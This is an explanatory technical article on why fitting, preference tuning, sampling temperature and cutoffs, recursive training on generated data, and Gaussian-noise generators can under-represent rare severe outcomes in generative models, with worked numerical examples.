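# How preference tuning and distribution fitting treat rare severe outcomes in generative models

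## What does it mean for a model to under-represent rare severe outcomes?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling a large set of examples. Some generative models write text for chatbots, while others draw pictures, simulate weather or make up patient records for medical research. Developers usually build a model in two stages, first fitting it to the examples so that its output looks like the data, then tuning it towards the responses that people prefer. Most of the data and most of the responses that people compare are ordinary, so either stage may lose rare but severe events, such as the storm that overtops a sea wall or the one reply in a million that explains how to make a poison gas.

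A generative model is a probability distribution together with a way of drawing samples from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, works this out for text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To write, the software draws a token, appends it and repeats. Diffusion models, a common choice for images, are trained by adding noise to real pictures until only noise remains and teaching a network to reverse each small step. They generate an image by running the reversed steps from fresh noise. People sample from a generative model's whole distribution, rather than reading off only the top answer as they do with a classifier, so its entire shape matters, as Aboulalaâ points out.

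### Rarity, severity and the two cases

The tail of a distribution consists of the outcomes that are individually improbable or extreme in size. Tails shrink at very different rates. If the chance of exceeding a size x falls as e^(−x), going from 10 to 20 divides that chance by about 22,000. If it falls as 1/x², the same step divides it by 4. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than exponentially, so very large values remain plausible.

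Severity is how bad an outcome is, and it should be measured separately from rarity. A cold is common and mild, a heart attack is common and severe, having eyes of two different colours is rare and harmless, and rabies in a rich country is rare and nearly always fatal. A model can lose a lot of rare material, such as unusual surnames, without anyone coming to harm. Evidence that a model's output has become less varied is therefore only indirect evidence about how well it represents severe outcomes.

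Severe events also enter a model's output in two ways, which call for opposite targets. A depicted outcome is a severe event that the model describes or simulates, such as an extreme storm in a weather simulation or a critically ill patient in a set of synthetic records. A model should produce depicted outcomes at their real frequency. If one patient in a thousand dies, about one synthetic patient in a thousand should die, and a model that produces one death in ten thousand under-represents deaths. Aboulalaâ applies the same standard to text in general, saying that if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts of some kind, a model should write it 45% of the time in those contexts.

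Some severe events are harmful outputs from the model itself, such as working instructions for a weapon. The target frequency for these is near zero, however often they appear in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a misconception held by half of all people to illustrate how this kind of target differs from matching the data. Developers want a language model to contain the knowledge that the misconception is widespread, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

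Under-representation is therefore a fault for depicted outcomes but the aim for harmful outputs. A problem arises with harmful outputs if the training or test data never contain the event, because developers then have no example to train the model against, and a clean test result is little evidence that the model won't produce it. The subject of a text doesn't determine which case applies. A crime novelist who asks a chatbot for a poisoning scene is asking for a depicted outcome, but a working recipe inside that scene would be a harmful output.

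### Fitting a model to data

The standard method of fitting is maximum likelihood: choose the model's parameters so that the training examples become as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each example,

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ),

where q is the model's distribution and x₁ to x_N are the examples. This quantity is the cross-entropy loss. For language models it comes down to predicting the next token, and Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that this objective has stayed the same while models grew from 1.5 billion parameters to hundreds of billions. A model with no training beyond this prediction of its data is a base model.

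Minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence depends on the order of the two. With p for the data and q for the model that training adjusts, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the two directions as

forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

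reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)].

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the data, so maximum likelihood training minimizes the forward KL.

The order matters most for outcomes that the model leaves out. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a way of tuning diffusion models, explains that as the model's probability for an outcome that really occurs falls towards zero, that outcome's term in the forward KL grows without limit, while its term in the reverse KL goes to zero. Suppose that severe events make up 0.1% of the data, and that the model gives them a probability of 0.01% and keeps all other outcomes in their correct proportions. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.0014 and the reverse KL is 0.0007. If the model drops severe events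 altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to 0.0010.

Forward KL therefore rules out complete omission of anything in the training data, but it rises very little when a model gives a rare event a tenth of its true probability. *TMPO* also cites a general guarantee that if forward KL is below δ, the error in every outcome's probability is below √(δ/2). This guarantee is weak for rare events. With δ at 0.0014, it permits an error of 2.6 percentage points, which is 26 times the frequency of the severe event in the example. Only measurement can show whether fitted models actually get the probabilities of rare outcomes right.

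Researchers call the forward direction "mode-covering" and the reverse "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The best curve under the forward KL sits between the peaks and is wide enough to span both, while the best curve under the reverse KL covers one peak and misses the other. This difference appears when the model is too simple to match the data. A model that could reproduce p exactly would reach zero in either direction.

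Rare outcomes can also be lost when the training data are sampled and when the model generates text. The p in the loss is the distribution of the training examples, and an event that strikes one patient in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 patient records. If it is absent, neither direction of KL gives it any weight. At generation, according to Aboulalaâ, deployed chat systems normally use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of next tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, typically 90 to 95%, and discards the rest. This is meant to avoid nonsense, but it also gives the text a thinner tail than the fitted distribution. A rare outcome can still appear despite this cutoff, since describing a fatal illness may not require any improbable token. But anyone who wants to study the fitted distribution itself has to sample without the cutoff.

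### Tuning a model towards preferences

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. The standard fix starts with supervised training, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

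Comparisons come next. The model produces two responses to a prompt and a person, or another model, marks the better one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any response a single score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

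Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an output that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each recorded choice, summed over all the choices. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A preference comparison doesn't record how severe a bad response is. A rater who marks A as better than B does so whether B is slightly clumsy or would get somebody killed. The gap between two reward scores reflects how consistently raters choose one response over the other, so if they always reject both the clumsy reply and the lethal one, their choices alone don't distinguish the two. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the reward as capturing the order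 of preferences but not their strength.

The amount of tuning data is also a limit. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the release of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 supervised examples and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. If those 33,000 prompts had been drawn at random from everyday use, there would have been roughly a 3% chance that they included a behaviour that turns up once in a million prompts. Later recipes use much more data (Tülu 3, which is openly documented, has about a million preference pairs), and developers can look for bad behaviour deliberately, but only if they have already thought of it.

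In the final step developers adjust the model so that its responses earn high scores while it stays near its starting point. Writing π for the model under adjustment and π_ref for the frozen starting model, they maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it is meant to keep the model close to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to prevent mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few typical answers where many are valid. This is the reverse KL, with the starting model in the place of p. It heavily penalizes text that the starting model would hardly ever write, but only lightly penalizes dropping a rare kind of text that it would write. Developers can use the forward KL instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on a small open model trained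 for mathematics and got better results from the reverse, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematics requires. Simulating patients or storms requires more varied outputs than mathematics does.

The objective has an exact solution: the ideal tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(response) · e^(r/β).

When two responses differ in score by one point, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.2. A response with a positive initial probability and a finite score never falls to exactly zero, though it can come very close. The formula treats low scores the same way whether raters marked a reply down because it is dangerous or because it describes something grim. Developers want this reduction for harmful outputs, but it would be damaging for descriptions of grim outcomes.

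Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They turned the solution above around, so that β · log(π/π_ref) plays the part of the score, and put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ),

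where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers can minimise this directly on stored comparisons, with no sampling from the model during training. "Preference tuning" covers both routes. By 2026, as Lambert describes, it is one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the merging of specialist models into one.

### Putting a number on the tail

The simplest measure is the exceedance rate, the share of outcomes beyond a stated severity threshold. By this measure, a model under-represents severe outcomes when the outcomes it depicts have a lower exceedance rate than real ones at a threshold that matters. But the rate does not reflect how far beyond the threshold an outcome lies.

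Two more measures come from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define the value at risk at level β as the lowest amount such that, with probability β, the loss will not exceed it. (This β is a probability, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The 95% value at risk is the loss that separates the best 95% of outcomes from the worst 5%. The 95% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over that worst 5%.

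In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 model outputs, 990 have no loss, 9 have a loss of 10 units each, and 1 has a loss of 1,000, for a total of 1,090. The right-hand column below shows the results if the worst output has a loss of 10,000 instead.

| Measure | Worst loss 1,000 | Worst loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.09 | 10.09 |
| Exceedance rate, losses above 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 95% value at risk | 0 | 0 |
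| CVaR, worst 5% | 21.8 | 201.8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 109 | 1,009 |

The 95% value at risk is 0 because more than 95% of the outputs lose nothing, and it stays at 0 however bad the last output becomes. The mean does change, but it would also be 1.09 if every output lost 1.09, which would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. The average of the worst 1% distinguishes the two cases. Here, those ten outputs lose 1,090 in total, so their average is 109, whereas it would be 1.09 if every output lost the same amount. Chen and colleagues choose CVaR for language-model outputs for much the same reasons. Most outputs are normal, so an average can hide the bad ones, and a single quantile doesn't reflect how bad the outputs beyond it are.

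People often describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, which is correct for continuously distributed losses. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR), warn that the common definitions can give different values when the loss distribution has jumps. Oliveira (2026) makes the same point in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*. The example above is an extreme case because its 95% value at risk is 0, so all 1,000 outputs lie at or above it. Averaging them gives the overall mean of 1.09, whereas the worst 5% average 21.8.

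CVaR also depends on the chosen severity scale. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) applies CVaR to the toxicity of language-model responses, scored from 0 to 1. On a scale with a ceiling, an insult and an incitement to murder may both score near the top, and averaging the scores cannot recover the difference in severity. With a suitable scale, CVaR can be a training objective as well as a measurement.

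### Rare events at the scale of deployment

A harmful output that is rare per query can still occur often when many people use a system. If it occurs once in a million queries and the system handles a million queries a day, it will occur once a day on average. If queries are independent, about 37% of days will pass without an event and 26% will have two or more. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a similar figure for mid-2025. At that volume, a one-in-a-million event would occur about 2,500 times a day.

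The usual evaluation set has only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event, even if its queries perfectly resemble real ones.

The same overall rate can also arise in different ways. Every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, or one query in a million might produce one every time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a specified behaviour its elicitation probability. Anyone who finds a query that always produces a harmful reply can reuse it at will.

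## Does fitting the data under-weight the tail?

In principle, fitting gives every outcome its correct weight, however rare. Suppose that nᵢ of the N training examples show outcome i. If the model can represent any distribution, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when outcome i gets a probability of nᵢ/N, its share of the examples. These shares are correct on average even in small samples, and they approach the true probabilities as N grows. A large enough model with enough data would therefore show a death that has a one-in-a-thousand chance in about one of every thousand cases.

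Real models have limited capacity and limited data, and both limits affect rare outcomes more than common ones.

### How the loss weighs a rare event

The loss weights each error by how often the outcome occurs, so rating a 0.1% event at 0.01%, as in the earlier example, adds only 0.0014 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) to the average loss. Rating a coin flip at 47.4% instead of 50% adds the same amount. A developer who watches only the average loss can't tell these two errors apart. The formula also has no term for severity, so the increase is the same whether the event is a sprained ankle or a collapsed dam.

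Frequency also affects how quickly training corrects an error. A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. Under plain gradient descent, each step moves a logit in proportion to the gap between the token's frequency in the data and its current probability. For the severe event, this gap is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. For a common outcome whose probability is also ten times too low, at 5% instead of 50%, the gap is 0.45, which is 500 times as large. *ForTIFAI* (2025), which proposes a modified loss, makes the related argument that confident predictions on common tokens can dominate the training signal, so that the model under-represents less frequent patterns.

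Given enough steps, training would still correct the under-weighting of the rare event, unless the model has no capacity to spare for it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training a model with limited capacity to packing a knapsack. To minimize average loss, the model has to store whatever reduces the loss most per unit of storage, which means leaving out facts that come up too rarely.

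They tested this by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text and training models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the text, and it improved steadily only once their share passed 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still close to zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models have a lower threshold, so they can retain material that small ones drop.

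This experiment tested whether models recall exact facts, such as a birth date, not whether they learn how often a kind of event occurs. A model needs very little capacity to store that one patient in a thousand dies. It probably needs much more to store which patients die and how their illness develops, so a small model could generate deaths at the right rate but in the wrong patients or after an unrealistic course of illness.

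### Outcomes missing from the sample

An event of probability p is absent from n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. A dataset therefore needs about 3/p examples for a 95% chance of including such an event at least once. For the event that strikes one patient in 100,000, this is about 300,000 records, far more than the 10,000 in the earlier example. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, uses the formula (1 − p)ⁿ to calculate how many distinct phrases a text of a given length should contain.

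An unbiased method can still miss a rare event most of the time. If an event's true probability is one in 100,000, about nine in ten datasets of 10,000 records will not include it, and a model that matches one of those datasets exactly will give the event no probability. If a dataset happens to include the event once, the model will put it at one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Averaged over many datasets, the estimate is correct.

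We can estimate the combined probability of the outcomes missing from a dataset without knowing what they are. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of examples whose outcome occurs exactly once in the dataset. An outcome of probability p has a p(1 − p)ⁿ chance of being absent from n examples and then appearing in the next one. Its expected contribution to the share of one-off examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when p is small. The first expression, summed over all outcomes, gives the expected unseen probability, and the second gives the expected Good–Turing estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a formal version of this result.

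Suppose a million patient records include 30,000 combinations of diagnoses that occur only once. About 3% of new patients will then have a combination that the records lack. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces an error bound that puts such an estimate, made from a million examples, within about half a percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence. That is precise enough for the total share of such patients, but half a percentage point is five times the frequency of a 0.1% event. The estimate also does not show which combinations are missing or how many are fatal.

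A simple table of counts would give every unseen outcome a probability of zero. Neural networks use the same parameters for similar contexts, so they give some probability to sentences that never occurred in training. Researchers can't easily check whether they give the right amount, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by building a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model, an early OpenAI design, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web. Then they treated that model's output as the language to be learned. They drew 1 million sentences from it to train new models, some of them GPT-2 models and one an LSTM (an older kind of neural network), and another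 500,000 sentences for testing. The error on a sentence x was

log q(x) − log p(x),

where p is the sentence's true probability in the artificial language and q is the new model's estimate. A negative error means that the new model rates the sentence too low.

The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and underestimated the rarest ones most. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error in log probability over sentences drawn from the true language equals the negative forward KL divergence, which is below zero for any imperfect model. The greater underestimation of rare sentences is more informative, though sentence length may explain part of it, since long sentences have low probability and more tokens over which errors can add up.

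The error disappeared for both rare and common training sentences by about the fifth pass through the data, so the model evidently had the capacity to give rare sentences the right probability. The error remained for test sentences, which were outside the training set. When the researchers trained on fresh sentences, up to 30 million in total, the error fell and then levelled off above zero.

Because probabilities sum to one, models that underestimated rare sentences must have overestimated something else, and they didn't overestimate common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the 15 million results. The model overestimated the heavily edited versions, so it did put plenty of probability in its tail, but on garbled text instead of the language's rare sentences.

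The models were small by present standards. They had an easier task than models of real language, since most of them had the same design as the model that produced the sentences. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that real language probably has more structure than their artificial one. They found larger errors when they made the artificial language more predictable, which suggests that the problem could be worse for real text.

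A model can under-weight rare sentences without under-weighting severe events. The probability that a model depicts a death is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that depict one, and many of those sentences are common. Suppose a model halves the probability of every rare sentence. If rare sentences describe deaths as often as common ones do, the share of deaths among the model's well-formed sentences stays the same. The share falls only if deaths are concentrated in the rare sentences, and this experiment did not examine whether they are.

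### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the LeBrun experiment with a current large model. In the closest recent work, *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models. In one test, they took a partly written text, forced the model to continue with each of many possible next tokens, and had another model judge whether the finished text was acceptable. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the model's ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones, and larger models separated the two only slightly better. This resembles the garbled tail of the GPT-2 experiment, but the judge assessed only whether a token was acceptable, not how probable it should have been.

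Other comparisons are less direct. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that in every base model it tested, the probability of a grammatical sentence fell steadily as its words became rarer. Some decline is expected, since sentences with rarer words are less common, and the study did not test whether the decline was too steep. Tanaka-Ishii compared novels with long texts from four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and found consistent differences in how the novels and the model texts repeat phrases. Those are chat models, so tuning after pretraining could explain the differences.

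Repeated training on the same text can make unseen continuations less probable. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this in models with an n-gram memory, a table that stores a separate learned vector for each short run of tokens. If a rare context was followed by only one word in training, each further pass raises that word's probability and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of the other words that could have followed. To test how local this effect is, the researchers removed a random 2% of three-token contexts from the loss during the second pass. The gap between validation and training loss then grew by 0.007 nats for those contexts, compared with 1.018 nats when they were left in.

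Rare contexts had the largest gaps, probably because training had included the fewest of their possible continuations. But the same repetition improved predictions of unseen continuations in a similar transformer (the standard design for language models) without the memory table. Developers also rarely repeat data in the main stage of training, so the problem is more likely to appear in fine-tuning on small datasets. The gap did reopen when Yu and colleagues took a model with the table and continued training it on small, repeated sets of code and mathematics. Too much training can also harm an ordinary transformer. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) found that overtraining a small GPT on data with known probabilities moved its predictions further from those probabilities.

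Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a more encouraging picture. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match,

C(p) = Σ p(x)²,

and divided the model's figure by the figure for the population it was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

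The researchers first fitted thousands of small models to artificial languages with known probabilities and found errors in both directions. They then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every combination of model and survey had a median within 10% of the correct value. On programming problems, two of the models started out too varied and two too uniform, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Small datasets could make a model less accurate. One model started near the right diversity on the US General Social Survey but reached a ratio of 2.22 before it recovered.

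Skobelev and colleagues also proved that C(p) and C(q) differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), so a model with close to the lowest possible loss can't be far off in diversity by this measure. This bound and the experiments are good evidence that supervised fitting does not inherently favour typical answers. Preference tuning can reduce diversity through separate mechanisms.

The result is less reassuring for severe events, because squaring a small probability makes it negligible. If people choose a question's four answers 50%, 30%, 19.9% and 0.1% of the time, a model that drops the last answer and keeps the others in proportion has a ratio of 1.002, which would pass as almost perfect calibration. The study also dealt with text and multiple-choice answers, whereas diffusion models of continuous quantities such as rainfall have a separate difficulty with heavy tails.

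### What sampling removes

Even a model with perfectly fitted probabilities can lose its tail when software draws text from it. One common setting is the temperature, T, which changes the probability of each next token to

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's logit. This is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and below 1 the common tokens gain at the expense of the rare ones. Another setting is the nucleus-sampling cutoff, which is 95% in the example below.

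Suppose a model is writing a patient record, and its fitted probabilities for the outcome are 90% for "recovered", 9% for "worsened" and 1% for "died".

| Sampling method | Recovered | Worsened | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cutoff | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| T = 0.7, no cutoff | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.16% |
| T = 0.5, no cutoff | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.012% |
| T = 1.5, no cutoff | 79.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |
| T = 1, 95% nucleus | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

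A temperature of 0.5 cuts deaths by a factor of about 80, and the cutoff removes them entirely. A temperature of 1.5 produces deaths at nearly four times the fitted rate, so a high temperature cannot replace a correct distribution.

The two settings have different effects on an outcome that develops over several steps. If a patient dies only after four successive setbacks, each with an 18% chance, the total probability of death is about 0.1%. The 95% cutoff keeps both options at every step, so the death rate is unchanged. A temperature of 0.7 reduces the chance of each setback to about 10%, making death about nine times rarer.

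If a model's tail mixes nonsense with valid rare sentences, as in the GPT-2 experiment, a cutoff can't remove all the nonsense without also removing some valid sentences. Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the cutoff freely at every step and found that even the best choices either discarded acceptable tokens or let in unacceptable ones. The losses multiply over a long text, so a strict cutoff that removes 5% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps leaves only about 8% of the valid texts reachable. The researchers' measure counts all valid texts equally, so it doesn't give the share of real-world probability that is lost. A patient simulation needs the correct frequencies and would not benefit from making every valid record equally likely.

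The same settings can make harmful replies less frequent, but they can also hide them from testers. A developer who tests only at a low temperature may never see a reply that users can get at a higher one.

### Training on generated data

When one model's output becomes training data for the next, sampling losses can accumulate. Suppose that a severe event makes up 0.1% of real cases and that each model in a chain is fitted to 1,000 cases. The first model uses real cases, and each later model uses cases drawn from the one before it. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no severe case. If models give no probability to events missing from their training data, an event that is lost can never return. About 53% of chains will have lost it by the second generation and 84% by the tenth. In the chains that keep the event, it becomes more common, averaging about 0.6% by the tenth generation,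 so the average across all chains is still 0.1%. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when it removes rare gene variants from small populations.

More data slows this drift, but it doesn't help if each generation samples at a low temperature, because each new model correctly learns frequencies that the previous round of sampling has already distorted. If every model fits its training text perfectly and then generates text at T = 0.7, two rounds have the same effect as one round at T = 0.49, which would reduce the probability of the death in the table from 1% to about 0.01%.

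The best-known work on this subject is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The problem is now usually called "model collapse", but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, and only one of them is the disappearance of rare data. They also examined a 2023 preprint of the Shumailov work. In its simplest example, researchers fit a bell curve to data, draw new data from the curve and repeat. The curve narrows towards a single point and the tails vanish. The preprint proves that error grows, but this error comes from the curve's centre drifting away from the true centre, not from the loss of the tails.

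The preprint's language experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on its own output. Its perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some text that the original model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the tail did not disappear. That may be too generous, since losing rare text would be expected to cause the same shift towards high-probability text.

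Their main objection is that many of these experiments discard all earlier data at each round, which developers don't do in practice. According to the theory summarised in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variance inevitably shrinks towards zero if generated data replace the real data each round, but the process can remain stable if generated data are added to the real data. In experiments with diffusion models, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a stable distribution when 90% of the data in every round was fresh. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that maximum likelihood can avoid collapse on accumulating data even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof needs standard statistical assumptions and enough samples per round, and the paper also constructs cases without those assumptions in which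 collapse is arbitrarily fast.

Mixing in real data isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse either. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work in which collapse persists despite it. There is little direct evidence for large language models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that large-scale tests of realistic mixtures remain scarce, and its own experiments cover only one round of training on generated text.

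Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse avoidable but still see a real threat to the tails. They distinguish average loss over all real data from average loss over improbable data, which can get worse while the overall average stays stable. For example, a chain of models could keep its overall loss almost constant and still generate a 0.1% event at a tenth of its true rate.

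## Can models that start from Gaussian noise produce extreme events?

A language model can write "900 mm of rain" as easily as "9 mm", because each is only a short string of characters. Generators of weather, share prices and other numerical data instead calculate each value from random noise. This noise is nearly always Gaussian, which has a very light tail. A draw lands more than 4 standard deviations from the mean about 6 times in 100,000, and more than 8 about once in a quadrillion. To produce storms and crashes at their real frequency, a model has to stretch the rarest noise values enormously, but a neural network can only stretch its input by a limited factor.

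### How noise becomes a sample

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector of Gaussian noise, z, into a sample, f(z), and the discriminator classifies data as real or generated. Developers train the two against each other and then keep only the generator.

At each denoising step of a diffusion model, the network estimates the noise in the current sample. The software subtracts part of that estimate and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. A flow model instead moves the starting noise along a smooth path, and a network gives the direction and speed at each moment.

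Once training ends, the weights no longer change. Each of these models is then a fixed function that converts Gaussian numbers into a sample.

### Why limited stretch keeps the tail light

A function is Lipschitz if there is a finite number L such that, for any two inputs a and b,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|.

L is the most by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The argument that such a function cannot make a light tail heavy has four steps:

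1. Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as max(0, x). With finite weights, each layer has a limited stretch, and the stretch of the whole network is at most the product of these limits.
2. A noise vector at distance |z| from the origin therefore produces an output within L · |z| of f(0), the output for zero noise.
3. An output further than r from f(0) requires noise further than r/L from the origin.
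4. The chance of such noise falls roughly as e^(−r²/(2L²)), so the output's tail must fall at least that fast. A heavy tail such as 1/r² falls more slowly than this for every value of L, so beyond some size the model produces too few extremes.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, give a sharper version. If the output is a single number and the noise is standard Gaussian,

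P(|f(z) − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−t²/(2L²)),

however many noise variables the network receives. More data or more layers may lead to a larger L, but the tail keeps the same general shape. They prove similar limits for some other kinds of noise, including noise spread evenly over a cube or a sphere.

The Cauchy distribution shows how much a function must stretch Gaussian noise to produce a heavy tail. It is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The function tan(π(Φ(z) − ½)) turns a Gaussian number z into a Cauchy number, where Φ(z) is the chance that a Gaussian draw falls below z.

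| Noise value z | Required output | Stretch at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 14 | 33 |
| 3 | 236 | 770 |
| 4 | 10,050 | 42,000 |

The stretch grows without limit. A network can copy this curve over a limited range, but not all the way out.

The proof needs an extra step for diffusion models because they add fresh noise during sampling. Tam and Dunson treat the starting noise and all the later noise as one long Gaussian vector. The sample is then a function of that vector, with a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of the bounds for each step. The theorem covers flow models only if their overall map is Lipschitz, which has to be shown for each model.

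The theorem doesn't give the event size at which the model starts to fail. With L = 10, the chance of an output more than 100 from the mean is at most 4 in 10²², but with L = 100 the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. A thousand diffusion steps that each stretch distances by 1% would allow L to reach about 21,000. Rainfall and fires also have physical maximums, so their tails can't follow a power law forever. The practical question is whether trained models fail at sizes that actually occur.

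### Tests on Cauchy data and share prices

Tam and Dunson drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution and trained several GANs and a diffusion model on them. In such a sample, half of the points lie within about 1.7 of the centre, but roughly 100 points are more than 100 away and roughly 10 are more than 1,000 away. Samples from the diffusion model and from every GAN, whatever its depth and number of noise inputs, matched the centre well but contained no outliers. A variational autoencoder, which also passes Gaussian noise through a network, failed to train.

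They also trained a GAN on daily returns of the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average from January 2008 to April 2024 (4,096 days). The generated returns reproduced the correlation between the two indices but were much more concentrated in size than the real returns.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. A network with a large enough L could have reached the outlying training points, about a hundred of which were beyond 100. The trained networks evidently didn't learn the steep part of the curve, perhaps because it affects so few examples and the loss weights errors by frequency. Using a different kind of noise removes the theoretical limit but doesn't add more extreme examples to the training data.

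### How to check a numerical tail

A quantile plot compares generated and real samples by rank. The analyst sorts both, then plots the largest generated value against the largest real value, the second largest of each, and so on. If the distributions match, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the generator's upper tail is too light, the points for the largest values fall below it. The analyst can also compare exceedance rates, which are the fractions of each sample above a fixed threshold, such as the share of days with more than 100 mm of rain.

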